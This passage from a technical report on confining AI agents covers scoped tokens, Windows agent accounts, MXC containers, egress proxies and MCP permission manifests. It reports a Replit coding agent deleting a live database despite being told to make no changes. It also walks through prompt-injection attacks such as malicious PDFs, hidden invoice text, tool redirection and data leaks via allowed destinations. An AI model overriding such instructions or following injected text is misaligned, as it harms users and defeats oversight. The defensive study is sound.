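| Pay a supplier added today | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Email an outside address | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes | No | No | No | Refuse |

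If the agent borrows the user's login, the accounting system and the mail server can check only the permissions in the user column. They would then allow every action in the table, including the two requested in the malicious PDF, except the payment for another office. If the agent instead uses a shared service account with the permissions in the agent column, the clerk can use the agent to pay another office's invoices, which she is not allowed to do herself.

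Most companies already have the information for three of the columns. The user's permissions are in the staff directory, the agent's are in its registration, and the organisation's rules are in its policies. The task column is harder to fill in because the clerk types a sentence rather than a list of permissions.

### Predicting what a task needs

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether software could identify the permissions a task needs. The study used 600 invented tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each task was labeled with which of 15 permissions it needed, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained a classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

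The system grants a permission only if the department is allowed to have it and the classifier predicts that the task needs it. It then applies three rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests, with exceptions for departments whose work requires both. The classifier is a version of RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough for a company to run itself. Noyan compared it with a simple statistical method based on word frequencies and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model that received six worked examples.

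To measure the benefit, Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk and used an agent with all 15 permissions as the baseline. Limiting the agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the total weight, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. The classifier removed 78.3% of the weight that remained under the department limits. This comparison is more useful than the one with the baseline because few companies would give every agent every permission.

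These percentages count every permission the system removes, including ones the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. In Noyan's test, 23% of the tasks lacked at least one permission they needed, so the agent would have had to ask for more or give up. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that a version fit for practical use should leave fewer than 10% of tasks short of a permission and have a precision of at least 0.90, meaning roughly that at least 90% of the permissions it grants are needed. No version met both conditions. On its own, Haiku left 11% of tasks short, compared with 21% for RoBERTa at the same settings, but it granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for RoBERTa.

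The rules against combining certain permissions removed no additional permissions while the RoBERTa classifier was working. Without a classifier, they reduced the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Most of the blocked tasks needed only one permission of the forbidden pair. Noyan suggests applying the rules when the agent tries to use both permissions, but did not test this.

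All the tasks were harmless, so the study doesn't show how the system performs under attack. For the invoice agent, one clear advantage of the design is that the classifier reads the clerk's request before the agent opens any PDF, so an instruction inside the PDF can't change the first grant. The design would help less in a case like Anthropic's staff test, where the user pasted in the attacker's instructions. Noyan accepts that the classifier would grant too much access if an attacker could influence the task description. The classifier also learned from the same six departments it was tested on, so it may do worse elsewhere.

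Some of the errors came from overly broad permissions. A single permission covered all database reading, whether the data was public or confidential, and it accounted for 34% of the weighted excess that the classifier granted. Noyan expects splitting such permissions to help more than further improving the classifier. A company could likewise give the invoice agent separate permissions for purchase orders and supplier bank details.

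### Passing work to another agent

Suppose the invoice agent asks a second agent to check purchase order 118. If the invoice agent passed on its own token, the second agent could also make payments, and the accounting system would attribute them to the invoice agent. The OpenID Foundation warns that after several such handoffs, the last system may be able to identify only the last agent in the chain, not the person who started the work. Uber's credentials address this problem by naming every actor in the chain.

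The second agent should also receive less authority than the first. The invoice agent can, for example, exchange its token at the authorization server for one that permits only reading purchase orders. The server must refuse any request for more authority than the original token granted.

Another way uses tokens that their holder can narrow without asking the server. Zhou and Zhang mention a research system that uses *macaroons*, a token format of this kind. They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a text into a code. Without the key nobody can produce the right code, and nobody can work back from the code to the key. The accounting system keeps a secret key *k* and gives the invoice agent a token with the identifier *id* and the code

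*s₀ = HMAC(k, id)*

The invoice agent adds the restriction *r₁*, "only read purchase order 118", and uses the old code as the key for a new one:

*s₁ = HMAC(s₀, r₁)*

The first agent passes *id*, *r₁* and *s₁* to the second agent but keeps *s₀*. The second agent can add more restrictions in the same way. To remove *r₁*, it would need *s₀*, which it cannot compute from *s₁*. The accounting system has *k*, so it can recalculate the whole chain and then check that the request meets every restriction.

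This guarantee covers only that token. The second agent may have other credentials, and it can still send the contents of the purchase order anywhere its network access permits. Zhou and Zhang also point out that a language model may choose the initial restrictions. The mathematics only prevents later agents from widening a grant, so it can't correct one that was too wide from the start.

### Valid access and unwanted actions

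In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for business-software companies. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones. Lemkin restored the data.

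The agent had access to the database because it was building the application, not because anyone had stolen a credential. Nothing enforced Lemkin's instruction to stop. Giving the agent its own identity would have made the log clearer, but the agent could still have deleted the data. A token that gave it full access to a test database and only read access to the live one would have prevented the deletion.

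Narrower tokens don't help when the harmful action is the same kind of action as the task, as with the subscription renewal in OpenAI's guide. Another example is a dishonest supplier who receives an order for 1,400 euros and sends an invoice for 2,400, with hidden text that persuades the agent that the two match. The token would pass every check in step 5, because the agent is genuine, the clerk did ask it to pay this supplier's invoices, and the amount is below 5,000 euros. To stop the payment, the accounting system itself would have to compare the invoice with the purchase order.

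## Separate operating-system accounts for agents

A token lets the invoice agent make payments in the accounting system, but when the agent opens a PDF on the clerk's computer, the operating system checks the account the agent runs under, not the token. An *agent account* is an operating-system account for an agent, separate from the account of the person it works for. With one, a company can give the agent access to fewer files than the clerk has. Administrators have been able to create separate accounts for programs for decades, and since 2025 Microsoft has been building agent accounts into Windows.

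### How the operating system checks a file

When the clerk signs in, Windows creates a record of her account and its groups and attaches it to every process she starts. Windows calls this record an access token, but it is unrelated to the OAuth tokens that the accounting system checks. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* explains that programs launched by these processes, such as PowerShell or Python, normally inherit the account's permissions.

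Each file has an *access list*. Every entry in it names an account or group, some rights, such as reading or writing, and whether the entry allows or denies them. When a process asks to open a file, the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, compares the process's record with the list. In slightly simplified form, Windows does this as follows:

1. The kernel notes which rights the process has asked for.
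2. It goes through the entries in order and skips those that name neither the process's account nor any of its groups.
3. If a matching entry denies a right that is still outstanding, the kernel refuses the request.
4. If a matching entry allows some of the outstanding rights, the kernel ticks them off.
5. The kernel opens the file once it has ticked off every right. If the list ends first, it refuses.

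An account that appears nowhere in the list, directly or through a group, therefore gets nothing. Suppose the clerk's account, clerk-17, belongs to the groups Finance and Payroll readers, while invoice-agent belongs only to the group of all signed-in users. The same agent, with the same model and the same request, then gets different results under the two accounts:

| Request | Access list | Running as clerk-17 | Running as invoice-agent |
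|---|---|---|---|
| Read an incoming invoice | Finance: read, write; invoice-agent: read | Opens | Opens |
| Change an incoming invoice | Finance: read, write; invoice-agent: read | Opens | Refused |
| Read the payroll folder | Payroll readers: read | Opens | Refused |
| Read the clerk's saved cloud keys | clerk-17: read, write | Opens | Refused |
| Read an old export of supplier data | All signed-in users: read | Opens | Opens |

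A malicious PDF can still cause the model to look for payroll data, but the kernel blocks the read no matter which program the agent uses. The same check would have stopped the attack in Anthropic's staff test if Claude Code had run under an agent account without access to the credentials file.

As the last row shows, a new agent account gets every permission granted to all users, and old shared folders often have such permissions. An administrator has to find these folders and tighten their permissions before relying on the account.

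The kernel also makes this check only when a process opens a file, not each time the process reads from it. If the clerk removes the agent's entry from a file's access list, a program that already has the file open can usually keep reading. Withdrawing access immediately therefore also requires stopping the agent's processes. Any text the agent has already copied into its own folder or sent to the model will still be there.

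### Windows agent accounts and the agent workspace

Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced agent accounts on 16 October 2025, together with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls through a user's programs and files. Windows creates a standard account for the agent, without administrator rights, only once the user enables the feature. The programs that Copilot Actions operates also run under this account. The user can share files with the agent much as she would with a colleague who has an account on the same computer.

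Microsoft also requires agents that integrate with Windows to have a trusted signature, so that it can block malicious or badly behaved ones by revoking their signatures. Like a SPIFFE credential, though, the signature stays valid if an attacker hijacks the agent through a document.

In November Microsoft gave more detail about the *agent workspace*, a separate Windows session in which the agent has its own desktop. The agent can work there while the clerk uses her computer, with only a limited view of what she is doing. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the workspace as more efficient than a full virtual machine for common tasks. According to Microsoft's *Preparing for what’s next* (2025), Windows attributes everything the agent does there to the agent's identity, and administrators can track these actions with their usual event-log tools. The workspace was then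 in private preview, and policies for managing it were in public preview.

The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so turns it on for every user of the device, some of whom may not know it has been enabled.

The agent account can request access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, turning the feature on gave agents read and write access to all six when they needed it, and the only way to prevent this was to turn the feature off. This was hard to reconcile with Microsoft's promise a month earlier that agents would get only the resources a user explicitly granted.

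Microsoft changed this in December with preview build 26100.7344, and Windows now asks the user before an agent accesses the six folders. Each agent has a settings page with three choices: always allow, ask every time or never allow. The user can change this setting at any time, but it applies to all six folders together, so she can't allow Downloads and block Documents. Agents can also access any folder open to all signed-in users, such as the public profile, and any program installed for all users.

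This still falls short of Microsoft's published principles, under which an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". "Always allow" has no expiry, and access to six folders is broad for an agent that needs invoices. Attachments from strangers usually end up in Downloads, while Documents may hold contracts and salary letters. An agent with access to both can read an attacker's instructions in Downloads and find sensitive data to steal in Documents.

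Microsoft warns of this kind of attack in its October announcement and on its support page, explaining that models can produce unexpected outputs and that malicious content in a document or user interface element can override an agent's instructions. The agent might then send out data or install malware. Because Copilot Actions works from what is on the screen, a web page or dialog box could carry the malicious instruction as well as a PDF. A separate account reduces the number of files the agent can reach if it follows such an instruction, but does not make the model less likely to follow it.

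### Session isolation and what has shipped

The 2025 preview was built around Microsoft's own Copilot. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), published on 2 June, introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit for developers of any agent. The developer lists the files and network destinations that a program needs, and Windows enforces the list. MXC offers several kinds of container, including restricted processes and small virtual machines. The kind that gives the agent an account is called *session isolation*.

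A Windows session has its own desktop, clipboard and input devices. An agent in a separate session can't read a password the user has just copied or type into the user's open windows. File permissions alone wouldn't stop it from doing either. Microsoft recommends session isolation for long-running work alongside the user. Each session runs under its own user account, and Windows attributes all of the session's activity to that account.

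That account can have a local identity or one from the Entra directory. A local account exists only on one computer, so a file server elsewhere normally won't recognise it. If the invoices are on such a server, invoice-agent needs an identity in the company's directory or another credential. Giving it another credential could bring back the shared service account that the agent account was meant to replace.

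In June, MXC was an early preview. Microsoft's code repository listed session isolation as requiring a test build of Windows, and Origin reviewed the code and found that restricted processes were the only stable option on Windows. In August, Microsoft still warned in the repository that some generated policies were too permissive and that nobody should yet treat an MXC profile as a security boundary. Microsoft promised to fix the known cases before wider release.

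MXC became generally available on 7 October 2026. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes session containers with a separate account, desktop and clipboard, and lists only the small virtual machines as experimental. According to the June post, the first release was limited to sessions without a graphical interface, so Microsoft appears to have added support for graphical sessions between June and October.

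Microsoft's June post described the directory identity as part of session isolation, but its October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, listed Entra's ability to distinguish agents from users among the features coming "soon". Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) also reports that Microsoft left these identity controls for later. Millward's *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026) reports that central rules through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, will also come later. These rules will at first cover process containers.

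*Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* (Noureen, 2026) reports that at its Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft presented MXC as a framework for governing agents. Microsoft also announced "local actions", which will let Copilot find, move, copy and rename files when a user asks. Vesti.bg's *Copilot става персонален и умен помощник в Windows* lists them among upcoming features.

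| Windows feature | What it provides | Announced status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent workspace | Separate account and desktop for agents such as Copilot Actions | Private preview, November 2025 |
| Folder choices for each agent | Consent for six folders together | Preview builds, December 2025 |
| MXC session containers | Separate account and session for other developers' agents | Generally available with MXC, October 2026 |
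| Entra identity for local agents | A way to restrict the agent without restricting the user | "Soon", October 2026 |
| Intune rules for process containers | Central restrictions set by the company | "Soon", October 2026 |
| Copilot local actions | File management on request | Announced November 2026, not yet available |

A company can therefore already use an agent account as a ready-made control on a single Windows computer, but connecting that account to the company's other systems may still take custom work. Microsoft was warning against relying on MXC in August, so it would be sensible to test each policy before using it. An administrator could run a program inside the container that tries to open the payroll folder and the clerk's saved keys.

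Working out which folders the agent needs will take some trial and error. MXC can report the accesses it refused, but according to Clubic, only for process containers on Windows. Developers who choose a session container have to find the missing permissions some other way.

Microsoft also supports agents without their own account. Its *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the developer's session. Windows can tag the agent's processes so that logs distinguish them from the developer's, and containers and filters restrict individual tool calls. This suits developers, whose agents need the same tools and settings as they do. But the tag only improves the log. The kernel still bases the agent's access on the developer's permissions, so the agent can do anything the developer can unless the containers prevent it.

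### Separate users on Linux and in Codex

Linux has long used separate accounts for programs. Web servers, for example, commonly run under an account that can read the website's files but not the administrator's. For the invoice agent, an administrator could create a user called invoice-agent and set a purchase order's permissions like this:

`-rw-r-----  clerk  finance  order-118.pdf`

The clerk owns the file and may read and write it, members of the finance group may only read it, and everyone else has no access. The kernel uses the first category that fits the process. If invoice-agent belongs to the finance group, it can read the file but not change it. Access control lists can set permissions for additional users where these three categories are too coarse.

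Sometimes a restricted account needs to run one privileged command, such as restarting a printing service. The Unix tool *sudo* can let it run that command with another account's rights. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, use this temporary elevation as a model for agents because the extra permission ends with the command.

The kernel's part of this is built in, but the rest is a custom control. The company has to create the account, pass the clerk's requests to it, return the results and delete the account later. MXC has session containers only on Windows. On macOS and Linux, it restricts processes instead, so the company still has to do this work itself.

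According to OpenAI's documentation, the preferred version of the Windows sandbox for Codex, its coding agent, runs the agent's commands under dedicated local users with fewer rights than the developer. File permissions limit where these commands can write. A firewall rule blocks network access for the user reserved for offline work, and because the rule applies only to that user, it doesn't affect the developer's own connection.

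Setting up these users requires an administrator's approval, which many employees can't give. Without it, Codex falls back on a weaker version that runs commands under the developer's own account with some rights removed. This version uses settings in the commands' environment to keep them offline, but a program can ignore such settings, as with Brex's proxy. Codex now also supports MXC, so OpenAI may come to depend less on its own design.

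### App permissions on phones

Phones went further than desktop computers by separating apps from one another. Android gives each app its own Linux user ID, so the kernel prevents a game from opening a banking app's private files even though the same person installed both. iOS similarly confines each app to its own storage area. On both systems, apps must also ask permission to use shared resources such as the camera or contacts.

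Windows is moving in this direction. Help Net Security's *Microsoft tightens Windows security with app transparency and user consent* (2026) describes plans for Windows to ask the user before an application accesses files, the camera or the microphone, and to record the answer so the user can change it later. Phonandroid's *Windows 11 : Microsoft prépare un énorme changement* (2026) compares the prompts to those on Android and iOS.

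App permissions suit agents less well, because an agent's job changes with each request. Permission to access files may make sense for a photo editor, but it's hard to predict from that permission what an agent will do with the files next week. The file and photo pickers on phones offer a better model. The user selects one document, and the app gets access to that document but not the rest of the folder. The clerk could select twelve invoices in the same way, which would both state her request and grant the permission for it. This works only if she knows in advance which files the agent needs, and she may have delegated the job to avoid looking for them.

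Apple and Google also let apps publish specific functions for AI assistants to call, through App Intents and AppFunctions respectively. A notes app might offer "create note", for example. The app carries out the function with its own data and permissions. This gives the assistant narrower access than letting it operate the screen, but it depends on the app's developer offering the right functions, and it doesn't give the assistant its own account.

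### Privilege controls in four open-source agents

Pirch and colleagues examined whether agents already have protections like those of an operating system. In their analogy, the language model is an untrusted user, tool calls are like the requests that programs make to the kernel, and the agent's runtime should check those calls as the kernel checks requests. They assumed that an attacker could message the agent or plant content for it to read, but could not access the computer directly.

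They chose the most popular GitHub project of each of four types. OpenClaw, which Brex uses, is built for broad functionality. IronClaw has security as a main goal, Nanobot has a small codebase, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs an existing agent inside a protected environment. Several protections failed even against an attacker with modest abilities.

In all four agents, the code that controls file access runs at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over the process can get around the file controls. Amp had a related weakness, since it could edit the list of commands it was allowed to run. An agent account avoids this problem for files because the kernel decides who has access, and a standard account has no right to change it.

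Pirch and colleagues found only limited management of permissions for individual tools. IronClaw has four broad permissions, for actions such as reading workspace files and calling other tools. It also runs tools in a restricted environment, but only if the agent calls them directly, not through an MCP server. NemoClaw does better by putting the whole agent in a sandbox, limiting it to certain paths and preventing it from accessing credentials directly. However, an attacker can still register new tools or redirect a trusted tool to a different program.

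An attacker can redirect a tool by changing the setting that determines where the computer looks for programs. The agent then asks for a trusted tool by name and gets the attacker's version. An agent account wouldn't prevent the swap, but the substitute would run with the agent's permissions, so it could not open the payroll folder either.

Accounts help less with another weakness the researchers found in all four agents. The results of different tool calls go into the same model context, so text from a malicious PDF can influence a later call to a trusted tool. Operating systems keep each process's memory separate, and Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call only the data it needs. None of the four agents had a deliberate policy for this.

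The sample is small, and the study leaves out coding agents, whose environments the researchers consider more tightly controlled. The study also doesn't show how many companies run agents with weak privilege controls. But the flaws come from the programs' basic design, so a company that installs OpenClaw has them too unless it adds its own controls. OpenClaw alone accumulated more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities between November 2025 and May 2026, five of them critical. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established operating-system techniques could mitigate many of the problems, although some agent capabilities remain insecure by design.

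### Where an account falls short

An access list controls who may open a file, but not for which task. If the clerk gives invoice-agent the supplier folder on Monday to match bank details, the agent can still open it on Thursday when she asks it to rename some scans. A company could instead create a session for each task, give it access to only the necessary files and remove it afterwards. MXC's session containers already have steps for creating and removing a session. However, a person or program must still predict which files the task needs, and Noyan's classifier could not yet predict permissions reliably.

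In the 2025 preview, Microsoft acknowledged that some company computers kept management profiles for agent accounts after the agent had finished. Accounts left behind by former employees are already a common problem, and a company that creates an agent account for every task could have many more leftover accounts.

Several tools may also share one grant of access. Windows runs packaged MCP servers from its on-device registry under a separate agent account, without direct access to the user's files, credentials or open windows. If a server needs the user's files, Windows asks the user for consent. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, this consent applies to the host app, the program through which the user accesses the servers, so every MCP server the app uses gets the same access. A user might approve access for a server that reads invoices and thereby also give it to one that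 converts currencies. Both servers can connect to the internet, so the currency converter could send the invoices out.

Write access can let an agent get around its account's restrictions. Suppose a hijacked agent saves a spreadsheet with a harmful macro in the clerk's Documents folder. The agent's account can't open her cloud keys, but if she opens the spreadsheet and allows the macro, it runs under her account and can open them. Windows grants both read and write access to its six folders. It would be safer to have the agent read from one folder and write to another, and to have the company check the second folder's contents before anyone opens them.

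Local permissions also apply only on the computer itself. The kernel can refuse to open a local copy of the supplier list, but it cannot control access to the copy in a cloud accounting system. If the agent has a token for that system, the token and the system's own rules determine its access. When the agent changes a file in a synchronised folder, the clerk's synchronisation program uploads the change to cloud storage with her credentials, so the local log may name the agent while the cloud service's log names her.

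Even with a separate account, the kernel can't distinguish wanted from unwanted uses of a file the agent is allowed to read. The invoice agent needs the supplier list to check who sent each invoice, so the kernel also lets it read the list when it is following instructions in the malicious PDF to email the list out.

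## Sandboxes, virtual machines and network limits

A separate account keeps the invoice agent out of the payroll folder, but it doesn't normally limit where the agent can send the files it is allowed to read. A *sandbox*, or boundary on what a program can reach, can limit both which files the agent reads and where it sends them. Sandboxes range from a few extra rules for one process to a separate computer in a data centre. They differ mainly in how much the agent's programs still share with the user's computer, known as the *host*.

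### Four levels of isolation

A *restricted process* is an ordinary program that runs under extra rules enforced by the operating system. It uses the host's kernel and usually the host's installed tools, so it starts quickly and a developer's usual software still works. If a rule allows too much, the program may reach other files that its account can open. A flaw in the kernel could expose the whole computer.

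A *container* gives the programs inside it their own view of files, processes and network connections. It can also include its own versions of the tools an agent needs, which someone then has to keep up to date. The programs still rely on the host's kernel, and a flaw in the kernel or the container software could expose the host. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this risk in their own system, which uses the container software Docker, and suggest adding Linux protections such as AppArmor.

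They also measured how much containers slow down MCP servers, by running five servers with and without one. The container added between 89 and 321 milliseconds to the start-up time on a Mac, and between 181 and 433 milliseconds on a Linux machine. Once the servers were running, common operations such as reading a file took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on the Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux. An agent usually waits far longer than that for the model's next reply. The figures exclude the time taken to download and install each server.

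A *micro-VM* is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A *hypervisor*, software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones, separates the micro-VM from the host. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, a program inside can't reach the host's processes or files except as the boundary allows. An attacker who takes over the micro-VM's kernel therefore needs a second flaw, for instance in the hypervisor, to reach the host. One recent reason for wanting this protection, according to Microsoft, is that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. Each micro-VM needs memory for its own kernel, but Microsoft expects one computer to hold more micro-VMs than full virtual machines. Compatibility can also be a problem, since a Linux micro-VM won't run a Windows accounting program.

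The agent can also work on a separate cloud machine. Windows 365 for Agents gives it a Cloud PC, a Windows computer in Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft says that if an attacker takes over the agent, the impact stays within a disposable cloud instance. This protects the files on the clerk's laptop, but if the Cloud PC holds a token for the accounting system, the attacker can make the same payments from there.

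| Method | Shared with the host | What a flaw could expose | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Kernel, installed tools and often the user's account | The account's files or the whole host | Programs fail if they need something the rules forbid |
| Container | Kernel | The whole host | 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at start-up in the tests above, plus upkeep of the container's software |
| Micro-VM | Hypervisor and hardware | The host, if the attacker also gets past the hypervisor | Memory, a kernel to start and limits on which programs run |
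| Cloud machine | Nothing on the computer itself, but possibly accounts and synchronised files | Data and credentials on the cloud machine, and the systems they open | Another computer to pay for and manage, and files to transfer |

Stronger isolation doesn't make up for broad permissions. If a company gives an agent in a micro-VM write access to the supplier folder, the agent can delete the files as easily as it could from a restricted process. An attacker using prompt injection often doesn't need a flaw in the sandbox, because the agent already has enough access to do harm.

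### How MXC turns a policy into a boundary

MXC, Microsoft's toolkit for containing agents, offers several of these levels through one policy format. The October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, describes a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to change the site's code and may need to read the production server's configuration, but it shouldn't change that configuration. Without a boundary, it might decide that changing it is the fastest way to finish.

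For the invoice agent, a developer might want to contain a small program that extracts amounts and order numbers from PDFs. In the format of the June preview, slightly simplified, its policy could look like this:

```
filesystem:
  readonlyPaths:  C:\Invoices\Incoming
  readwritePaths: C:\Invoices\Results
network:
  allowOutbound:  false
timeoutMs:        30000
```

MXC then works roughly as follows:

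1. The developer lists the folders the program may read, the folders it may also change, and its network access. The policy can also restrict the clipboard and the display, and here it stops the program after 30 seconds.
2. Helper functions find the installed tools that the program needs, such as Python, and the developer adds their folders as read-only.
3. MXC translates the policy into the controls of the chosen container type. For a restricted process, IlSoftware.it explains, these are AppContainer on Windows, Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux.
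4. MXC starts the program inside the container, and the operating system enforces the limits while it runs.
5. If a malicious PDF gets the program to look for the supplier list, the operating system refuses access. The program can't add the folder to its own policy, because the policy is outside its control.

A policy may work differently on different operating systems. In its June code repository, Microsoft said MXC could not yet block or filter outgoing connections on Windows, so developers could not rely on the `allowOutbound` line there. On macOS, MXC lacked proxy support. The October announcement lists network destinations among the things MXC controls, so Microsoft has probably added the missing Windows support. A company that uses several operating systems should still test its policies on each.

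MXC has three modes to help developers find the right permissions. According to Clubic, *enforcement* blocks whatever the policy doesn't allow, *learning* blocks and records it, and *permissive* records it but lets it through. Permissive mode is useful for watching a whole task, but a company should use it only with harmless test documents, since the policy wouldn't block anything a malicious PDF tried to do. A person also has to remove unnecessary accesses from the record before making it the policy, as Brex found with its traffic logs.

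In October, not all of the isolation methods were ready:

| Method | Purpose | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|
| Process container | Fast containment of tools and generated code | Available on Windows 11, macOS and Linux |
| Session container | Longer work under a separate Windows account | Part of the October release, Windows only |
| WSL container | Linux tools on a Windows computer | Part of the October release, but the WSL feature it uses was in public preview in June |
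| Micro-VM | Riskier work behind a hypervisor | Experimental |
| MXC on Windows 365 for Agents | The same policies on a cloud machine | Planned as of June |

WSL, the Windows Subsystem for Linux, runs Linux programs on Windows. Microsoft (2026) hoped to make WSL containers generally available in the autumn. Exame lists them among the three isolation layers of the October release, but that doesn't confirm they have left preview.

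Microsoft recommends process containers for coding agents, whose users want quick responses, and micro-VMs for agents that process sensitive data or run untrusted code. The invoice agent handles bank details, so by this advice it should run in a micro-VM, the only container type that Microsoft still calls experimental. A company that wants to isolate the agent with a hypervisor now would have to use another product or a cloud machine.

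### What to put inside the sandbox

MXC can isolate a single piece of generated code, a tool, the harness or the whole agent. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, runs the code it generates in MXC process containers. The harness can stay outside the container, as in Microsoft's example of a coding agent in the developer's session.

This arrangement prevents the generated code from reaching the harness and its settings. The sandbox also lets routine commands run with fewer approval prompts, but it doesn't cover tools that the harness starts outside a container. IronClaw had a similar gap with tools on MCP servers.

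Docker Sandboxes instead put the whole coding agent in a micro-VM, so every program the agent starts is inside the boundary. The harness is inside too, where a hijacked agent might change its settings, so rules that must hold need to be enforced elsewhere. Docker lists separate layers for the network and for credentials, alongside the hypervisor, the agent's workspace and the Docker Engine.

Nvidia's OpenShell, whose network limits were too coarse for Brex, is a package for confining agents that run continuously. On Windows, OpenShell is built on Microsoft's MXC, which supplies the containment. According to Exame, Codex and GitHub Copilot also work with MXC, and support from Anthropic is planned. If many agents come to depend on MXC, companies will have fewer designs to test, but a flaw in MXC could affect all of those agents at once.

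Windows 365 for Agents contains everything the agent uses, including the desktop, in a Cloud PC that an administrator manages through Intune. This suits a company with many agents under central rules, but is less suitable for a developer whose agent constantly needs files and tools from her own machine.

### Why file limits need network limits

A sandbox that blocks only the payroll folder won't protect the supplier list, because the invoice agent needs that list for its work. If the network is open, a hijacked agent can send the list to any address on the internet.

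Bühler and colleagues tested the two kinds of limit with a program they wrote to steal an SSH key, a file used to sign in to other computers. Without a sandbox, the program read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. When the sandbox also blocked the file, the program couldn't read the key.

Companies often can't block either outgoing network access or file reading, because many tools need both. In an automated analysis of 296 popular MCP servers, Bühler and colleagues found that 83.1% needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files, so at least 57% must need both.

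*Egress control* limits the outside destinations to which a program can send data. One common design puts a proxy outside the sandbox and blocks every other route to the network. When the agent's software needs to contact the accounting system, it sends the request to the proxy, which checks the destination against a list and forwards or refuses the request. Without this block, software could bypass the proxy, as it can in Brex's design unless extra firewall rules are added. The block also has to cover address lookups, which the *ping* attack on Claude Code used to leak secrets.

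AgentBound uses a firewall instead. When it starts an MCP server, it looks up the IP addresses of the permitted sites and blocks all others. This needs no proxy, but a site's address may change while the server is running, and a large hosting service may use one address for several unrelated sites. A proxy that checks names handles both cases better.

Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can read a request's destination but not its contents. To inspect the contents, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, and the software in the sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate. Some programs accept only the original site's certificate, so they stop working behind a proxy that decrypts traffic.

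Data can still leak through an allowed destination. The invoice agent has to reach the accounting system to make payments, and the attacker may be a genuine supplier. A hijacked agent could put the names of other suppliers in the reference text of a payment to the attacker, who would receive them with the money. The destination and the amount would both be within the rules. If the company allows a cloud storage service, the agent might also upload the supplier list to the attacker's account on that service.

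Blocking more sites wouldn't help in either case. The accounting system could accept only the invoice number as a reference, and a proxy that decrypts traffic could allow uploads only to the company's own storage account. Some systems also label sensitive data and restrict where it may go.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Programs often receive their keys through *environment variables*, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. In the analysis of MCP servers, 79.6% of the servers needed to read such variables. If a variable contains a real key, a hijacked agent may be able to read the key and send it to an attacker, who could use it from anywhere until someone cancels it.

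A proxy can prevent this by adding the key after a request leaves the sandbox. The sandbox contains only a placeholder for the key. When the agent sends a payment request, the proxy checks that it is going to the accounting system, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. If the agent reveals the placeholder to an attacker, the attacker gets meaningless text.

MXC doesn't manage credentials in this way. Varlock's guide *MXC (Windows)* explains that MXC can force web traffic through a proxy on the same computer. Varlock's own software supplies such a proxy and gives the agent the placeholders. Docker includes a credential proxy among its own layers. A company can therefore buy this control instead of building a broker as TRM Labs did, though it still has to list which key goes with which destination.

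The proxy protects the key from theft but not from misuse through the agent. During the task, a hijacked agent can still send payment requests through the proxy, which will add the real key to each request that passes its rules. The accounting system therefore still needs its 5,000-euro limit and the short-lived, narrow tokens described earlier. The proxy is also a valuable target because it holds the keys and may read decrypted traffic. It should run where the agent can't change it.

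### Permission manifests for MCP servers

An MCP server on the clerk's computer needs its own boundary because the harness often starts it as an ordinary program, with the same rights as the agent. AgentBound addresses this with a permission system modelled on Android's app permissions. The server comes with a *manifest*, a short file that lists permissions such as reading files, running commands or using the network.

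Bühler and colleagues use language models to write these manifests for existing servers. GPT-5 mini reads a server's code and documentation and produces five drafts, with a reason for each permission. A larger model, GPT-5, combines the drafts into one manifest for the server's developer to review. The researchers created two sets of manifests for the 296 servers, one of them with Android's own permissions for comparison. This cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per manifest.

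When the agent starts a server, the user turns the general permissions into specific ones. "Read files" might become access to one invoice folder, and "use the network" access to the address of one service. AgentBound then runs the unmodified server in a Docker container that contains only those folders and variables and can connect only to those addresses. If the agent asks for a type of permission that the manifest lacks, AgentBound aborts the run.

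The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on only 21 manifests that developers either accepted or rejected. Bühler and colleagues sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% did not respond. Developers accepted 17 manifests and rejected four, and another four were still under discussion.

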